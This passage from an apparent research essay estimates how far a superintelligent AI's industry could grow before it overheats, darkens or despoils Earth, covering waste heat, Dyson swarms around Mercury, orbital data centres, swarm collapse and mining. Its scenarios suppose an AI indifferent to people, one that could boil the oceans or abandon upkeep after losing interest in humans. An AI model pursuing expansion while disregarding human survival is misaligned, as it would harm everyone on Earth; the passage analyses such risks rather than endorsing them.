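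He also worked through a case in which the robots keep Earth's average temperature at or below 27°C. They reach the heat limit when they make up 0.001 percent of the mass of living things, with 17 doublings still to go. After that, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, because the robots can't increase their total power. The remaining doublings take about seven months.

Any industry that kept to a heat cap would slow down in the same way. It could keep building at a constant rate but could no longer grow exponentially on Earth. Better machines would let the AI do more with each watt but would not remove the cap.

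Freitas's robots would need to stay fairly cool, since too much heat would burn or boil their food. An AI with fusion plants would have weaker reasons to limit heat. Hot surroundings make computers harder to cool, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information rises with temperature. These reasons might lead an indifferent AI to limit Earth's heat, but it would choose a temperature that suited its machines, and many machines work well at temperatures that would kill people.

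### Growth at the pace of today's data centres

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, made a similar calculation for an ordinary human economy. They started from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year, which is 2 × 10^13 watts, and let it grow at 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' power demand. Earth's surface would reach 373 K, the boiling point of water, in 67 years. They call this the Kelvin limit. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved to space.)

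Balbi and Lingam's date for Earth reaching boiling point depends on several of their choices. Their equation sets the heat Earth now radiates equal to the sunlight it absorbs and omits the greenhouse effect, which implies a starting temperature of about 255 K. Starting from the actual 288 K, their formula gives 62 years to boiling. Boiling is also much too late a threshold, as *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out. At the same growth rate, Earth would warm by 6 K in about 42 years.

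The largest problem with Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate is that they apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use, which makes their date too early. AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If data centres alone kept growing at 15 percent a year from that level, their heat would bring Earth's surface to boiling in about a century. Nobody knows whether they could grow so fast for so long, and Nachtrieb and Smith include high energy prices and more efficient chips among the things that might slow them.

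Growth of 15 percent a year doubles energy use about every five years. At that pace, people would have decades to react. The heat would become dangerous much sooner only if AI ran factories that copy themselves in a year or less.

### Solar panels, fusion and beamed power

The amount of heat also depends on the power source. Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the planet, as does power beamed down from collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that already reaches Earth, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they capture.

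That figure treats all the captured light as useful. A panel that turns a quarter of its light into electricity must capture four watts to deliver one. The next table compares the sources by the electricity they deliver. Apart from Balbi and Lingam's 0.3, its values are based on illustrative efficiencies.

| Source of power | New heat on Earth per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fusion or fission plant, 40% efficient | 2.5 watts |
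| Power beamed from space, 85% efficient at the receiver | 1.2 watts |
| Black solar panels, 25% efficient | up to 1.2 watts |
| Black solar panels, 100% efficient | 0.3 watts |

Real panels would often add less heat than the third row suggests. Clouds reflect much of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground would not remove them. Panels over forest or sea, which are already dark, would add little heat, though they would shade whatever lived below.

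Solar panels on the ground could capture at most about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, even if they were perfect and covered the entire planet. That coverage would warm Earth by about 27 K and leave no light for plants. An AI that wanted more power on Earth would have to bring in sunlight from space or use nuclear fuel, and all the energy from either source would add to Earth's heat.

### What boiling the oceans would take

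Writers on AI risk often say that an AI might boil the oceans. Freitas puts the mass of the oceans at 1.36 × 10^21 kilograms. Heating this water from about 4°C to 100°C takes 5.5 × 10^26 joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3.1 × 10^27. The total is the energy Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 950 years. Freitas estimates that the heat from burning the whole biosphere, if spread evenly, would warm the sea and land by only about a hundredth of a kelvin.

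The AI could get enough fuel to boil the oceans from seawater itself. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use, and Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough of it to boil them more than 4,000 times over. Boiling them once would take about 11 years at 10^19 watts, half a million times present energy use. Pressure from the steam would also raise the boiling point of the remaining water above 100°C.

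The oceans could start to disappear at much lower power. A very humid atmosphere can radiate only so much heat, however hot the surface becomes. Past that limit, the planet keeps warming and the sea evaporates even if industry stops growing. Estimates of the limit from climate models vary, but some put it at the equivalent of little more than 10 percent extra sunlight. Even then, evaporation would take thousands of years, and people outside shelters would have died of heat or hunger long before. "Boiling the oceans" is best understood as shorthand for overheating Earth, because actually boiling them would take about ten more doublings of power than making the planet unlivable.

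### Pollution, mining and land

An AI could stay within Freitas's heat limit and still ruin Earth. If it got its 10^15 watts from coal, it would release about 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, roughly as much as people have released since the Industrial Revolution. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures suggest the world's fossil fuels would last about 20 years at that rate. The greenhouse effect would do far more damage than the waste heat.

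If the AI used solar panels that were 25 percent efficient, it would need about 20 million square kilometres of sunny land, much of which could be desert. That is larger than Russia and about 13 percent of all land. Mining could affect a larger area. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. If extraction rose 50-fold along with energy use, it would remove the equivalent of a 12-millimetre layer of rock from all the world's land every year.

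An AI that built its machines from carbon could leave living things alone without running out of material, if it had power sources other than the energy they supply. Living things might still attract it as a concentrated source, since by Freitas's figures they are about 23 percent carbon by weight, while ordinary rock is about 0.03 percent. But he also estimates that seawater holds some 35 times as much carbon as the biosphere, as dissolved carbon dioxide, and that carbonate rocks hold thousands of times as much as the biosphere.

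An AI that cared even slightly about people could deal with most of this. It could filter its smoke, treat its waste and put its mines where few people live, using a modest part of its energy. Heat is different because dealing with it creates more heat.

### A heat cap, early departure and clean launch

To keep Earth habitable, the AI would need to cap its heat output on Earth early, probably at around 10^15 watts or less, and put further growth in space. Balbi and Lingam describe a similar path for civilizations in general, which could generate power and shed heat over a much wider area in open space, or move heavy industry to lifeless worlds. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) likewise describes carbon-free power as a stopgap and predicts that energy-intensive production will leave the planet. Balbi and Lingam caution that a civilization might overheat its world before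 it moved its industry.

A cap would delay the AI somewhat but would not trap it on Earth. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 6.3 × 10^7 joules. If the AI used a tenth of the 10^15 watts for launches, and only a tenth of that energy reached the cargo, it could still send up about 5 billion tonnes a year, more than twice the world's annual steel output. It would probably need to launch much less, since machines that could copy themselves from lunar or asteroid material would have to leave Earth only once.

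The launches would have to be clean, however. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to carry about 100 tonnes into orbit. Sending up 5 billion tonnes a year would take 50 million flights and release over three times as much carbon dioxide as fossil fuels now emit. Rocket soot in the upper atmosphere would add to the warming, and exhaust and burnt-up spacecraft could damage the ozone layer. An AI could make its methane from carbon dioxide already in the air, launch less, or use electric launchers, but it would have to develop these methods before its industry grew too large for Earth.

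Competition would make the cap harder to keep. If several AIs shared Earth, each would gain from its own extra factories, while all of them and the humans bore the heat. A single AI could decide to stop at 10^15 watts, but rivals would need an agreement and a way to detect violations. Large amounts of waste heat are easy to see from orbit, which would help with detection.

### Orbital data centres in late 2026

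Companies already want to move some AI computing into space. In its February notice of SpaceX's application, the US Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), quoted the company's description of its planned satellites as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's full power. On November 25 the FCC licensed up to a million of them, under the name Starmind. They would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. In orbit they would have almost constant sunlight and would radiate most of their heat directly into space. (The infrared from a vastly larger swarm would be a problem for Earth.)

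SpaceX's plan for orbital data centers is a long way from removing industry from Earth. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX has until November 2033 to deploy its first satellite. Its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches annually, but regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Four independent cost models estimate that computing in orbit costs about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. The FCC declined to do an environmental review. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to refuse the licence, but SpaceX itself has told investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's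 *Daily News Feed* (2026).

Amazon, which also opposed the licence, called the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said it would take centuries, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon is a competitor, but its estimate is about right on the scale that matters for Earth's heat. Even if SpaceX met its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year, it would take 200 years to put as much power in orbit as humanity uses now, and Freitas's limit is 50 times humanity's current use. Faster growth would shorten the time needed, but SpaceX would need far more rockets.

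SpaceX's plans for data centres in orbit show that an industry might start to leave Earth long before heat forced it to, because sunlight in orbit is nearly constant and the company needs no land or grid connection there. The plans are weaker evidence about what an AI would do. A superintelligence with self-copying factories might find space cheaper much sooner than SpaceX has. Or it might keep finding, as SpaceX's critics do, that one more data centre is cheaper on the ground, until Earth was too hot for people. To keep Earth cool, the AI would also have to build its chip plants, mines and rocket factories in space, as well as its data centres.

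## Sunlight and heat on an Earth inside a Dyson swarm

Moving industry into space would remove its heat from Earth's surface, but a large enough swarm of collectors around the Sun could still make the planet uninhabitable by blocking its sunlight or warming it with infrared radiation. Most arguments about reserves concern the lost sunlight, which is probably the easier problem to solve.

Little has been published on either problem. Figures below without a source are original estimates, based on simple geometry and the energy-balance formula for industry on Earth. They are good enough to show how large each effect is, but not to predict a climate.

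### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization might build a swarm to send probes to every galaxy it could reach. Machines mine Mercury and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. The paper assumes that the collectors deliver a third of the light they catch as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, that half of the planet is suitable for making collectors, and that turning mined rock into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

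Half of Mercury would cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with 3.92 kilograms of collector per square metre, equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick. If the AI made no provision for Earth, the planet would lose nearly all its sunlight. (Collectors scattered at random would overlap and let about 37 percent of the light past, so the AI would have to space them carefully.)

Earth would lose most of its light in the final two or three years of the swarm's construction, ending around year 36. Because of the five-year delay, fewer than 1 percent of the collectors would be working when the last material was removed from Mercury. The number working would then double about every eight months. People who noticed a 1 percent loss of sunlight would have less than five years before the swarm was complete.

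The 31-year figure doesn't account for the heating of Mercury itself. The blogger thequantummilkman calculated in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that beaming the Sun's whole output to the planet would heat its surface to 97,000 K. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the beam would reach only about 10^24 watts before Mercury was gone, but that would still heat the surface to about 20,000 K. No known material stays solid above roughly 4,000 K. If the AI kept the surface at 2,000 K, near the melting point of much of the planet, and half of the energy went into lifting material, disassembly would take about 850 years.

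This objection is sound, but an AI could avoid most of the delay by building lighter collectors. At 1.5 grams per square metre, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need only a five-thousandth of Mercury's mass, or about 7 percent of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Mercury could shed the heat from launching that much in two or three years at 2,000 K. So the exact date means little, but physics doesn't rule out a swarm within decades.

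### The gap that Earth needs

Earth receives 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, the fraction that Yudkowsky used in his argument about sunlight. To let all of that light through, a swarm would need a hole covering a larger fraction of its surface. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from every part of its disc reaches every part of Earth's daytime side, so the hole has to leave all those paths open. The two fractions would be the same if the Sun were a point.

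Together, the lines form a cone that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At a distance r from the Sun, the radius of the cone is

h = R(1 − r/D) + Er/D,

where R is the Sun's radius (696,000 kilometres), E is Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and D is the distance between them (149.6 million kilometres). Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 57.9 million kilometres, which makes h about 429,000 kilometres. The hole is therefore about 860,000 kilometres across, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon. Its share of the sphere is

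h²/(4r²) ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5,

or 14 parts in a million. This is about 30,000 times the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth.

If the hole in the swarm were sized as though the Sun were a point, people on Earth would see only a tiny patch of the Sun through it. Daylight would fall to about a thirty-thousandth of normal, or about 13 times as bright as full moonlight.

Nearly all the light that passed through the correct hole would miss Earth, because the beam would be more than 4 million kilometres wide when it reached Earth's orbit. The AI could catch most of this light with further rings of collectors between Mercury's distance and Earth, each with a smaller opening than the last. The rings closest to Earth would have to face their warm sides away from the planet. Even without these rings, the AI would lose only 14 parts in a million of the Sun's light, and enough of them would bring the loss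 back down towards 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

### Keeping collectors out of the gap

The hole in the swarm must always face Earth, which orbits the Sun once a year, but a collector at Mercury's distance orbits once every 88 days. The plane of every orbit passes through the centre of the Sun, so each collector crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit, even if it spends most of its time far above or below that plane. The AI therefore can't keep the hole open by leaving some orbits empty.

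One published estimate of the gap assumes a clear band all the way round the swarm, which would give Earth an open view of the Sun throughout the year. The estimate treats the Sun as a point, so the band covers only about 0.004 percent of the sphere. Accounting for the Sun's true width raises this to 0.74 percent. A swarm of objects in ordinary orbits could not keep the band empty, because every such orbit crosses it.

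The AI could instead time the orbits so that no collector was in the way when Earth came into line, or turn each collector edge-on as it crossed. A collector moving at 48 kilometres per second would take up to about five hours to cross the hole. The average collector would need to be edge-on for about seven minutes a year, or in practice roughly four hours every three decades. This would hardly reduce the swarm's output, but the AI would have to track an enormous number of objects for as long as it wanted Earth to have daylight.

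Very lightweight collectors could avoid ordinary orbits, because sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) gives 1.53 grams per square metre, about a thirtieth of the weight of kitchen foil, as the density at which this push on a perfect mirror balances the Sun's gravity. Both forces weaken with the square of distance, so such a mirror can hover almost anywhere. At Mercury's distance, a mirror of about 1.6 grams per square metre would have just enough net pull towards the Sun to circle it once a year, in step with Earth. A swarm of these mirrors, with those above and below the plane of Earth's orbit tilted slightly, could keep a hole permanently pointed at Earth. Collectors that absorbed light would be pushed about half as hard, so they would have to be about half as heavy.

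Hovering collectors drift when nudged, and they are unstable close to the Sun. McInnes finds that a dense cloud of them can be stable, because a collector that moves outward receives less light through the cloud and falls back. His model is simple and the cloud in it has no gap, so collectors beside the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth would probably still need steering.

### Dark but not necessarily frozen

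A complete swarm would hide the Sun, but the energy it captured would still leave as waste heat. The exception, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), is any energy that the swarm sends out of the system in another form, such as radio waves. Once a swarm at Mercury's distance reached a steady temperature, its outer surface would be about 360°C and would glow in the infrared with the full power of the Sun.

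Earth would receive as much power from that glow as it now receives from sunlight. It might absorb a larger share of the glow than it does of sunlight, because clouds and ice reflect much less infrared than visible light. If Earth absorbed all the infrared and the ground warmed as it does under sunlight, the formula gives a surface about 27 K warmer than today. But water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the infrared high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground cooler. If the greenhouse effect disappeared completely, the average surface temperature would be about 5°C. The temperature inside a closed swarm might therefore be tolerable for people, but they would live in permanent night, and plants would die.

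Earth would be colder if the AI used much of the captured energy in ways that did not soon turn it into heat, such as launching spacecraft or pulling matter off the Sun. If the infrared fell by a third, for example, the formula implies that Earth would cool by about 28 K.

### Why a gap makes the heat worse

Opening a gap in the swarm would restore Earth's sunlight, but the rest of the swarm would still heat Earth with infrared. Seen from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be a glowing disc 46 degrees wide, with the ordinary Sun shining through a hole in the middle. Earth would receive nearly twice as much power as it does now. The extra energy would come from sunlight headed away from Earth, which the swarm absorbs and re-emits as heat in all directions.

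Let f be the share of the Sun's output that the swarm captures and re-emits evenly in all directions. Earth still receives its usual sunlight, plus infrared equal to f times that amount. The added heat is f times the sunlight Earth now absorbs if Earth reflects 30 percent of the infrared, as it does of sunlight, and f/0.7 times if it reflects none. Putting these two values into the formula gives the range in the table.

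| Share of the Sun's output captured | Power captured | Warming with a gap for sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.8 × 10^23 watts | 0.1 K |
| 1% | 3.8 × 10^24 watts | 0.7 to 1.0 K |
| 10% | 3.8 × 10^25 watts | 7 to 10 K |
| 100% | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | 55 to 72 K |

Unless its heat is kept off Earth, a swarm can capture only about 1 percent of the Sun's output while keeping warming near 1 K. *Starry Messages* (2010) quotes a consistent rule of thumb from the astronomer Martin Beech that a 1 percent change in the Sun's brightness shifts Earth's surface temperature by about 1 K. Both warming estimates may be too low, because water vapour and melting ice could roughly triple the warming, which would bring the limit closer to 0.4 or 0.5 percent.

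Even 1 percent of the Sun's output is about 190 billion times humanity's present energy use. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a complete swarm could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy in at most six hours, if each probe had to deliver only a 30-gram self-copying machine. At 1 percent capture, the same launches would take up to 25 days. Capturing only 1 percent would cause a much longer delay if the machines had to weigh 500 tonnes, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that even a complete swarm would then need between 754 and 11,400 years.

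A small swarm would do less harm if it left no gap for Earth's sunlight. If collectors blocked 10 percent of the sunlight in every direction, including Earth's, their infrared would replace the lost warmth, and the formula gives at most about 3 K of warming instead of 7 to 10 K. Plants would get 10 percent less light. An AI might accept blocking up to several percent of Earth's sunlight, but blocking much more would damage crops and forests.

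### Sending the heat elsewhere

To run a complete swarm, the AI would have to keep roughly 99 percent of the infrared away from Earth. It could do this at the swarm by controlling which way the collectors radiate. A flat radiator emits most of its heat from its two faces and almost none from its edge, so collectors could keep their radiators edge-on to Earth and their other surfaces shiny. But radiators in a crowded swarm would heat their neighbours, which would then have to get rid of that heat too.

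Converting the energy to radio waves and beaming them out of the solar system would help, but not enough. Even ideal collectors near room temperature could turn only about 93 percent of sunlight into useful power, and the other 7 percent would warm Earth by 5 to 7 K if the collectors radiated it evenly. The AI would also be unable to use the energy it beamed away.

Sending heat back into the Sun would not provide a lasting outlet either. Centauri Dreams' *dyson sphere feedback a clue to new observables* (2022) describes calculations by Macy Huston and Jason Wright in which a star that receives some of its energy back expands and cools. In the long run, the system still has to release all the energy that the Sun's core produces.

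A shield near Earth looks more practical. It could be a ring of reflecting film with a hole in the middle to let sunlight through. It would sit about 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth, where an object can keep pace with the planet. To hide the whole glowing disc of the swarm, the ring would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres across, with a hole some 27,000 kilometres wide. Even at a kilogram per square metre, it would take only about four millionths of Mercury's mass. Several layers of film would be better than one, because a single warm sheet would radiate heat towards Earth.

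Light pressure would tend to push such a ring out of place. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) discusses the same problem for a solid sunshade and adopts an idea from the astronomer István Szapudi. A long tether connects the shade to a counterweight closer to the Sun, and the Sun's pull on the counterweight holds the shade against the push of the light. Szapudi's design has about a hundredth of the mass of a shade without a counterweight. Harry and Szapudi were considering ordinary sunshades, and nobody seems to have designed a ring that lets sunlight in while keeping a swarm's heat out. An AI able to take apart a planet could probably build one, but it would have to want to keep Earth at its present temperature, since leaving a gap in the swarm would not achieve that.

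### A swarm beyond Earth's orbit

Collectors farther from the Sun than Earth would never block Earth's sunlight. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines this arrangement for a sphere of solar cells, which lose efficiency as they get hotter. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete sphere would reach about 400 K, limiting its efficiency to 25 percent. Peters concluded that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could keep its cells cool enough and allow life on Earth to continue, because smaller ones would either overheat or block too much of Earth's light.

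A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit, however, would trap heat around the planet. Infrared from its inner surface would reach Earth from every direction, including the night sky, to which Earth now loses heat. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that this would warm Earth by 140 K. The simple formula gives that figure for a sphere about 1.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, but about 65 K for one 2.13 times as far, and either increase would kill everything on the surface.

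Peters therefore proposed a partial sphere of solar collectors at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, in the inner asteroid belt. It would generate 15.6 × 10^24 watts of electricity, or 4 percent of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 K. Peters told pv magazine that the collectors would cover 22 percent of the sphere, which implies that they would turn about 18 percent of the light they catch into electricity.

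The low warming depends on the panels releasing most of their heat outward. If they radiated equally from both faces, the formula would give 9 or 10 K of warming. To keep it below 3 K, the panels could send only about 15 percent of their heat back towards the Sun. Peters gives the cells a black outer layer to cool them from behind, so the result is plausible, but a cheaper design might not achieve it. He also notes that Earth would need some temperature control even with the partial sphere.

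The larger orbit requires far more material. Peters's partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, more than four times what Mercury probably contains, so the AI would have to take apart a bigger planet or use thinner cells. But it would get a few times as much power as it could safely capture from a swarm at Mercury's distance that radiated in all directions. Peters told pv magazine that such a project is "absurd and comical" today, and that he also meant it as a comment on climate change.

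*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) proposes 5.5 billion satellites in orbit around Mars, where they would never come between Earth and the Sun. Smith prefers Mars to Mercury as a base because Mars is cooler and easier to reach. He estimates that a collector at Mars would need 23 times the area of one at Mercury, but the correct figure is about 15; he seems to have used the length of Mars's year instead of its distance from the Sun. The swarm would supply only as much power as humanity uses now and would have no noticeable effect on Earth's climate, so it is weak evidence of what an AI could do with a swarm trillions of times larger.

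### Mirrors and lamps

Instead of leaving a gap, the AI could use mirrors on the swarm to reflect sunlight to Earth. Because the Sun is not a point, the reflected light would spread out, as light through the gap does. Light from a flat mirror at Mercury's distance would cover an area at least 2.2 million kilometres wide by the time it reached Earth, and only about one part in 30,000 would land on the planet. No arrangement of lenses and mirrors can avoid this without taking up as much of the Sun's light as the gap does.

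The AI could instead light Earth with lamps, making the light from electricity and aiming it in a narrow beam. If a tenth of the sunlight set aside for this ended up as artificial light on Earth, full daylight would use about 4.5 parts in a billion of the Sun's output. That is some 3,000 times less than a gap in the swarm would use without extra collectors behind it. An AI that wanted to give up as little energy as possible might well prefer lamps.

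Harry designed a system of this kind for the distant future, when the Sun will be too bright for life on Earth. Fusion reactors floating in the atmosphere of a giant planet would supply the power. A laser array 15 kilometres across would produce 1.73 × 10^17 watts of light with the colours of sunlight, minus the most harmful ultraviolet. The beam would go to a relay in Earth's orbit around the Sun, 60 degrees ahead of Earth or behind it, and from there to Earth. The relay would keep its position as Earth turned, so people would still have day and night and, for a long time, the usual seasons.

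Harry adds a reflector in orbit around Earth for a time when the planet's rotation has slowed greatly. He makes it about 10 kilometres wide so that it looks as large as the Sun, but that width would be right only at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. The orbits he describes are at least 20 times higher and would need a reflector nearly 200 kilometres wide. The error doesn't affect the main idea, but a small reflector would also have to withstand far more concentrated light than a larger one. Harry warns that a badly aimed beam could be catastrophic on the ground.

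Lamps would only need to supply visible light, which plants use and which makes up less than half of sunlight's energy. The AI could provide the rest of the warmth by letting in some of the swarm's infrared. But an Earth lit by lamps would depend on the AI more directly than one lit through a gap in the swarm, since every harvest would require the AI to keep the lamps on.

### What happens if upkeep stops

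Armstrong and Sandberg thought that preventing collisions between collectors would not be a major difficulty, because each could carry enough energy to correct its course. That is reasonable while someone is steering them. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculated that if the collectors of a full, unsteered swarm moved on random orbits, the average time before one hit another would be roughly the length of an orbit or less, or about two months for a swarm at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. Each crash would scatter fragments fast enough to destroy other collectors, and he estimates that the resulting chain of collisions could develop in little more than two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a filled swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately if left alone.

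An AI could delay collisions by sorting the collectors into belts that did not cross. Lacki finds that the pull of planets can change the shape of the orbits and make them cross within millions of years. In a tightly packed swarm, much smaller deviations could start collisions. Hovering collectors would collide more gently, because neighbours would barely move relative to each other.

The wreckage would endanger Earth even if the swarm had left it a perfect gap. Grinding a half-millimetre sheet into grains a thousandth of a millimetre wide multiplies the area that blocks light several hundred times, and nothing would steer the grains away from the line between Earth and the Sun. The planet could stay dark until sunlight and further collisions cleared the dust. In a smaller failure, where 1 percent of the collectors stopped turning edge-on but somehow avoided a crash, Earth would lose about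 1 percent of its light.

To keep people alive, an AI that spared Earth while building the swarm would therefore have to maintain the swarm or take it down safely. If it lost interest in people after a thousand years and did neither, the result could be as deadly as if it had never spared Earth.

### Removing matter from the Sun

The Sun contains more than 99 percent of the solar system's matter, and an AI might eventually want that matter as well as the light. Removing matter from a star dims it, because less weight presses on the core and fusion slows down. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) shows that removing matter can also change a planet's orbit. If the matter leaves the system gradually, the size of the orbit is proportional to 1/M, where M is the Sun's mass. The light reaching Earth is then proportional to LM², where L is the Sun's total output. If the AI stores the matter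 well inside Earth's orbit, the orbit stays the same and only the change in L affects the light reaching Earth.

The luminosity of a Sun-like star is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its mass. If the Sun lost 1 percent of its mass, then once it had settled, Earth would receive about 4 percent less light if the matter stayed inside Earth's orbit, and about 6 percent less if the matter left the system. In the second case, the year would also be about a week longer. The formula gives a cooling of about 3 or 4 K. Growing ice sheets and drier air could increase this to around 10 K. The last ice age was about 6 K colder than recent centuries.

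On a small scale, the same process could protect Earth from the Sun's slow brightening, which will otherwise make the planet too hot for life in about a billion years. Scoggins and Kipping estimate that removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms from the Sun each year, a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres, would keep Earth's sunlight constant. Depending on the method, this would use between 0.03 and 3 percent of the Sun's output. In Harry's simulation, which removes two and a half times as much, Earth stays in the zone where liquid water is possible for another 9.2 billion years, compared with 1.7 billion without any removal.

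Scoggins and Kipping estimate that removing mass would extend the main part of the Sun's life by 6 to 10 billion years, while Harry's simulation gives only 0.4 billion. Although the studies assume different removal rates, Harry's figure is probably better for the Sun because he simulated a single star losing mass. Scoggins and Kipping combined models of ordinary stars of different masses, and they acknowledge that this ignores the heavier elements already in the Sun's core.

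Removing large amounts of matter from the Sun would be slow if the Sun had to supply the energy. Lifting a kilogram off its surface and out of its gravity takes about 1.9 × 10^11 joules, so removing 1 percent of the Sun, about ten times the mass of Jupiter, would take its entire output for some 300,000 years. A swarm could darken or overheat Earth long before then.

An AI could remove material from the Sun faster by fusing some of the hydrogen it collected, since each kilogram fused would release enough energy to lift about 3,000 more out of the Sun. But removing 1 percent of the Sun in 1,000 years would take an average power of 300 times the Sun's present output. If a tenth of that became waste heat and spread evenly, Earth would receive 30 times as much power as it now gets from sunlight, and it would overheat long before the dimmer Sun could freeze it.

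## Keeping the biosphere, part of it, or only closed habitats

A planet with a mild climate and normal sunlight could still be unfit for people, who also need breathable air, rain, soil, protection from ultraviolet light and many other species. An AI's industry could ruin some of these within a season, while others would last thousands of years even if the AI did nothing to protect them. Figures without a source are standard values from earth science or rough estimates based on them.

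### What would fail first

| What people need | Likely cause of damage | Time until serious harm | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | Mining, erosion | Immediate where the AI digs | Centuries or more |
| Pollinators | Poisons, loss of habitat | One or two growing seasons | Decades, or never for extinct species |
| Ozone layer | Chlorine, rocket soot | Years | Decades |
| Stable carbon dioxide | Burning or clearing plants | Years to decades | Thousands of years |
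| Oxygen | Burning on an enormous scale | Thousands of years | Thousands of years or more |
| Magnetic field | Changes deep in the core | Probably beyond any timescale that matters here | Unknown |

The air holds about 1.2 × 10^18 kilograms of oxygen, enough for eight billion people to breathe for half a million years. An AI that burned every living thing and all the carbon in the soil would use up about half a percent of that oxygen. Even 50 million Starship flights a year would take more than 2,000 years to reduce oxygen from 21 percent of the air to 14 percent, a level at which people struggle to climb stairs.

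Carbon dioxide would be a problem much sooner. Burning all living matter would add about 260 parts per million to the air, which now contains about 430. Nelson (2018), in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2*, estimates that Earth's soil holds twice as much carbon as its air and that carbon stays in the air for about three years before leaving it. If an AI cleared the forests, the carbon dioxide level would change within a few years.

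Water stays in the air for only about nine days. Sunlight drives the water cycle, so rain would still fall somewhere without forests. But inland regions such as the Amazon get much of their rain from water that forests release into the air, so those regions would dry out.

Farming could survive the loss of bees better than wild plants could. World crop output might fall by only 5 to 8 percent, because wheat, rice and maize don't need animals to pollinate them. But nearly nine in ten species of flowering plant depend on animal pollination to some degree.

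Ultraviolet light makes ozone from ordinary oxygen, so the ozone layer renews itself, though slowly if the pollution lingers. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to close in the 2060s.

Factories on the surface could hardly disturb Earth's magnetic field, which comes from molten iron moving in the core. The field matters less to people on the ground than is commonly thought, because the air above them weighs as much as a ten-metre layer of water and stops most of the radiation that gets past the field. Life survived when the field fell to roughly a tenth of its present strength about 41,000 years ago.

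### Mining the Moon

The Moon would be convenient to mine because it has weak gravity and no life to protect, but it also raises most of Earth's tides. The Sun's tides are about 46 percent as strong as the Moon's, so without the Moon the highest tides would fall to about a third of their present strength. Weaker tides would harm shore life immediately. Because tides also help to stir the deep ocean, weakening them could alter currents and climate over centuries.

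The Moon's pull keeps the tilt of Earth's axis between about 22 and 24.5 degrees, which keeps the seasons steady. In 1993 Jacques Laskar and colleagues calculated that a moonless Earth could tilt anywhere from 0 to 85 degrees. Jack Lissauer and colleagues ran longer simulations in 2012, in which the tilt usually varied by only 20 to 25 degrees over hundreds of millions of years. That is still far more than today's variation and could bring severe climate changes, but these would take tens of thousands of years to develop, which would give an AI or the people in its care plenty of time to respond.

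Modest mining of the Moon would do little harm, because its tides and its steadying effect on Earth's axis both depend on its mass. A complete swarm of very light solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need less than a thousandth of that mass, and removing it would weaken the lunar tides by less than 0.1 percent. Even if the AI turned the whole Moon into a ring of machines on the same orbit, the ring's average pull would steady Earth's axis about as well as the Moon does, though most of the lunar tide would disappear. The greater danger from mining is probably debris that escapes the Moon and falls on Earth.

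### Why a continent cannot have its own climate

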